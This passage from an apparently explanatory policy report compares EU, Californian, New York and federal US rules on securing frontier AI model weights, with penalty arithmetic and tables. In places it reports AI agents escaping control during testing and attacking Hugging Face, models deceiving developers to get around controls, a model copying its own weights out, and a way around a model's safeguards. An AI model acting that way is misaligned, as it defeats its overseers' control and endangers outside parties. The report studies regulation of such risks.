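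It may not have applied, because most of the agents ran on an internal research model and the Act is aimed at models that companies place on the market. The code asks signatories to manage risks throughout a model's development, including before release, but a developer could argue that a model it never intends to sell is outside the law, even though such models are often the ones most worth stealing. By October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was treating incidents at AI companies as the first test of the new powers.

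### Too strict, or too weak?

Meta refused to sign because it thought the code would hold back innovation, and it accused Europe of "heading down the wrong path", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The innovation complaint is hard to apply to Commitment 6, because most of the listed measures are ones a careful developer would take anyway. The complaint is stronger for smaller companies that cross the computing threshold without being near the frontier.

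The experts who led the drafting share that last concern. In a statement published with the chapter, they said they had written it for about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better one, so that the AI Office would not have to spread its attention over many models that pose little systemic risk.

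They also asked for far more staff, with 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before enforcement began. The shortage matters because many of the code's security duties depend on the company's own judgement. The AI Office needs staff who can read a Model Report, see that a cap on outgoing data is too high to stop a gang, and say so before the gang exploits it.

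## What do American laws and orders require?

Congress has passed no general law on how companies must protect frontier models. The rules come instead from state laws, presidential orders and the Pentagon's conditions for its suppliers. Some bind companies and others are voluntary, and the government has not published one of the most important rules.

### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that trained such a model and, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

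Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics. One of them is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. SB 53 lets the developer choose which attackers to defend against, whereas the EU's code sets a minimum. A company with a weak framework therefore complies as long as it publishes and follows it.

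A large developer that fails to follow its own framework, or makes a materially misleading statement about following it, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty. The developer may black out details that would help an attacker, but must keep the full text for five years.

The threshold of 10²⁶ calculations may miss more models over time. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving about every eight months, a new model could match one that took 2 × 10²⁶ calculations 16 months earlier with 5 × 10²⁵, and SB 53 would not cover the new model's weights. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

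### When a theft becomes reportable

Developers have to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Weight theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

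Suppose the criminal gang from the European example copies a Californian developer's model weights, and the developer discovers the theft on 2 March. If the developer has signed the EU's code, its first report to the AI Office is due by 7 March. SB 53 requires no report, because nobody has been hurt. Its 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, because it covers only events that already meet the law's definition. If somebody uses the stolen model to injure people in June, the theft becomes reportable then, three months after the authorities had the best chance to act.

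The other kinds of incident mostly concern what a model does. One is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. In that event, the model must have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime unsupervised or evaded control. A model copying its own weights out of the company might qualify if a court valued the loss above $1 billion, but a person stealing the same file would not.

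Employees may be the attorney general's best source of information about poor weight security. SB 53 protects staff who manage these risks when they report a violation of the law. For example, if a company's framework promises that no copies of the weights exist on test servers and a security engineer finds one there, she can tell the attorney general, and the company may not punish her for it. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and update them monthly on any investigation.

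### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's text, published as *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), copies much of SB 53, including its thresholds, its clause on weights and its definition of a critical safety incident. The two laws differ mainly in enforcement.

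| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Account of weight security | How the developer "approaches" it | "In detail", how the developer "handles" it |
| Ordinary deadline for reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
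| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration | None | A statement every two years naming the company's main owners, and a share of the office's costs |

An earlier version of the RAISE Act was much stricter about weights. Developers would have had to report unauthorised access to weights if it suggested that the model could cause critical harm, even if nobody had been injured, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The bill also required reasonable cybersecurity protections, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that penalties would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The new office can write its own rules, including extra reporting requirements, so it might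 restore some of what the amendment removed.

The remaining penalties are small for a large developer. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for a company about that size is hundreds of times that amount. An American penalty would hurt mainly through bad publicity, or if the state proved many separate violations.

Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

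### Has Washington displaced the state laws?

An executive order of 11 December 2025 told presidential advisers to work with Congress on a uniform federal law that would override state AI laws, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). By its own terms, California's SB 53 gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order, and both state laws, California's and New York's, still stood in the autumn of 2026. New York finished its law three months after the order, and in November *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examined the choices California faced in implementing SB 53.

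Both states can also designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own. Developers can then meet a state's reporting duties by following the federal rule it designated.

### Can California punish poor safeguards anyway?

According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody. The closest clause in SB 53 covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but it applies only where the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, told Pho that narrowing the law had been a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen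 SB 53 after the hack*).

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which long predate frontier AI.

The complaint makes two main arguments. The first is that OpenAI deceived the public by saying it tested its models under strict control, while it allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The second is that testing dangerous models in a flawed environment endangers the public, whatever the company said about it. OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

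OpenAI responds that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. Its spokesperson told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the company had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the penalty would be

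80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

The total could be far higher if the court counted each customer whom OpenAI misled. The state also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. These orders could matter more to the company than the penalties.

A win for California would affect weight security too, mainly through the deception argument. A developer that advertised strong weight protection it knew it didn't have could face a similar claim. The nuisance argument would be harder to use after a theft, because a criminal's decisions would come between the careless developer and the people harmed by the stolen model, whereas OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face.

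The deception argument also shares a drawback with SB 53's penalty for breaking a framework. Both hold a company to its own commitments, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

### What the Pentagon can demand

The American government can also set conditions as a customer. The defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, has two sections on AI security.

The first, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), concerns the Pentagon's own systems. It gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a single cybersecurity policy for AI that covers threats such as tampering, prompt injection and model extraction. The Pentagon also had to review its existing practices and report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026.

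The second, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), applies to companies that develop, store or host AI for the Pentagon. It requires a security framework that covers a system's "numerical parameters (including model weights)" along with its source code, training data and methods, so the framework includes algorithmic insights as well as weights.

Section 1513 gives more detail than the state laws on how strong protection should be. The framework must match the level of protection to the national security risk that theft or alteration of the system would pose. The highest level must be similar to the protection of national security systems, the government computers used for work such as intelligence and military command. The Pentagon must also draw on existing NIST publications where it can. NIST's overlays for AI would be an obvious source, but they are unfinished.

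The Pentagon must build the framework into its procurement rules and extend existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, which assesses contractors that handle certain regulated data. A frontier developer that wanted a defence contract might then have to prove to an assessor that its model weights are secure, instead of describing their security in its own document.

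Section 1513 covers only systems that the Pentagon acquires, so a developer could sell the Pentagon one model and keep a stronger internal model outside the rules. The section also sets no deadline for the framework. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out that CMMC began with the defence act for fiscal 2020 and that the Pentagon finalised it only in the autumn of 2025. If the AI framework takes as long, it will be ready in about 2031, well after the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029.

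An update on section 1513 was due in June 2026. Congress did not require the Pentagon to publish the update or the August review, so contractors may learn little from either. They will have no new duties under section 1513 until the Pentagon changes its procurement rules.

### A voluntary order, and ten days later a ban

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown a striking ability to hack. According to an article in Just Security, the order's main parts are a clearinghouse and a review framework. The order sets up the clearinghouse so that AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can share information about software flaws and fix them, and it calls for a framework under which developers let the government review frontier models. Participation in both is voluntary. The final order allows 30 days for reviewing a model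 before release, down from 90 in a leaked draft, according to a comment quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*.

Under its own terms, the order cannot be used to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created one anyway without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. A national security memorandum, also from June, deals with protecting frontier models and data centres. Like the order, it directs federal agencies and does not by itself create duties for private companies.

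The government soon turned to export controls. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied them to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had to withdraw the models from public use. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that a message from Amazon about a way around the model's safeguards apparently prompted the measure, and criticises the government for acting without formal tests or agreed thresholds.

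Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider release. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

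*The Many Open Questions*, an October Lawfare article by Adam Conner (2026), argues that a company can hardly call the framework voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. It adds that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the framework requires any protection for weights.

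The term "de facto licensing" fairly describes June and July, when two leading developers changed their releases because the government wanted them to. It is harder to judge whether the term fits the August framework, because only people who have seen the framework can say what consequences it contains. A developer that ignored it might lose nothing or might face export controls.

### Are weights under export control?

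In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have added a category for model weights to the Commerce Department's list of export-controlled items. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before the category existed. It promised a replacement, but Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* found no sign of what form that would take.

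Without that category, the legal basis for the June 2026 controls is uncertain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers whether the government could have treated use of the models as an export of the information they might produce. This would be hard to argue because the answers don't exist until somebody asks for them, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access to information does not count as releasing it.

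An export rule for weights would do little against theft, because it would rely on exporters applying for a licence, which a spy would not do. It would apply to a developer that wanted to put a copy of its model in a foreign data centre, and the government could refuse permission or require better security there.

### The American instruments side by side

| Instrument | Who is bound | What it says about weights | Who checks | Sanction |
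|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Publish and follow a plan to secure unreleased weights | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same, in detail | A new state office and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
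| California's unfair competition and nuisance laws | Businesses generally | Nothing specific | The courts | $2,500 per violation for unfair competition, and court orders |
| Defence act, section 1512 | The Pentagon | Its policy must address tampering and model extraction | Congress | None stated |
| Defence act, section 1513 | The Pentagon now, its AI contractors later | Names weights among the parts to protect | Assessors, once the framework is part of certification | Probably the loss of contracts |
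| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies | Sets no security duty for companies | The executive branch | None for companies that decline |
| June 2026 memorandum | Federal agencies | Concerns the guarding of frontier models | The executive branch | None for companies |
| August 2026 framework | Nobody, officially | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| June 2026 export controls | Anthropic | Restricted access to two models, with no security standard for weights | Commerce Department | Penalties under export law |
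| January 2025 export rule | Nobody since May 2025 | Would have created an export category for weights | Nobody | None |

### Should Congress set a mandatory standard?

The case for a mandatory standard begins with the fact that state laws require companies to have a plan but don't require the plan to be good. ARI wants Congress to let federal agencies set and enforce formal standards, including minimum safety measures drawn from the industry's own commitments. It also objects that SB 53's requirements don't update automatically, because the yearly review only produces recommendations. Publishing a plan also does little to make a company consider harm to outsiders when it decides what to spend.

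The Center for American Progress reaches a similar conclusion because it worries about presidential power. It wants Congress to write clear requirements for frontier models and perhaps give the president temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure and court review. It describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at parts of this.

Opponents draw the opposite lesson from the same events. The James Madison Institute argues that any power regulators have to block a model will eventually become a political weapon, however well intended. It prefers the existing arrangement, under which developers voluntarily let CAISI, a Commerce Department centre, test their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done since 2024. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the voluntary programme created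 in June has already turned into compulsory approval, so keeping a scheme formally voluntary may not prevent the abuse the Institute fears.

The choke-point objection is strongest against licences to release a model, because an official could delay a licence over the company's politics or what its model says. A security standard for weights gives officials less room for this. An inspector would check how many copies exist, who can access them and how fast data can leave, none of which depends on what the model says. Voluntary testing by CAISI is a poor substitute for such inspections because it examines what a model can do, not how well the company protects the weights.

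A fixed list of measures would become outdated, however, because Congress is unlikely to revise a statute every time attackers improve. Congress could instead specify which attackers a developer must be able to stop and let the developer choose the measures, much as the EU's code does by setting a minimum attacker. The government would then need inspectors skilled enough to test the defences, and a developer that failed an inspection would need a court to appeal to.
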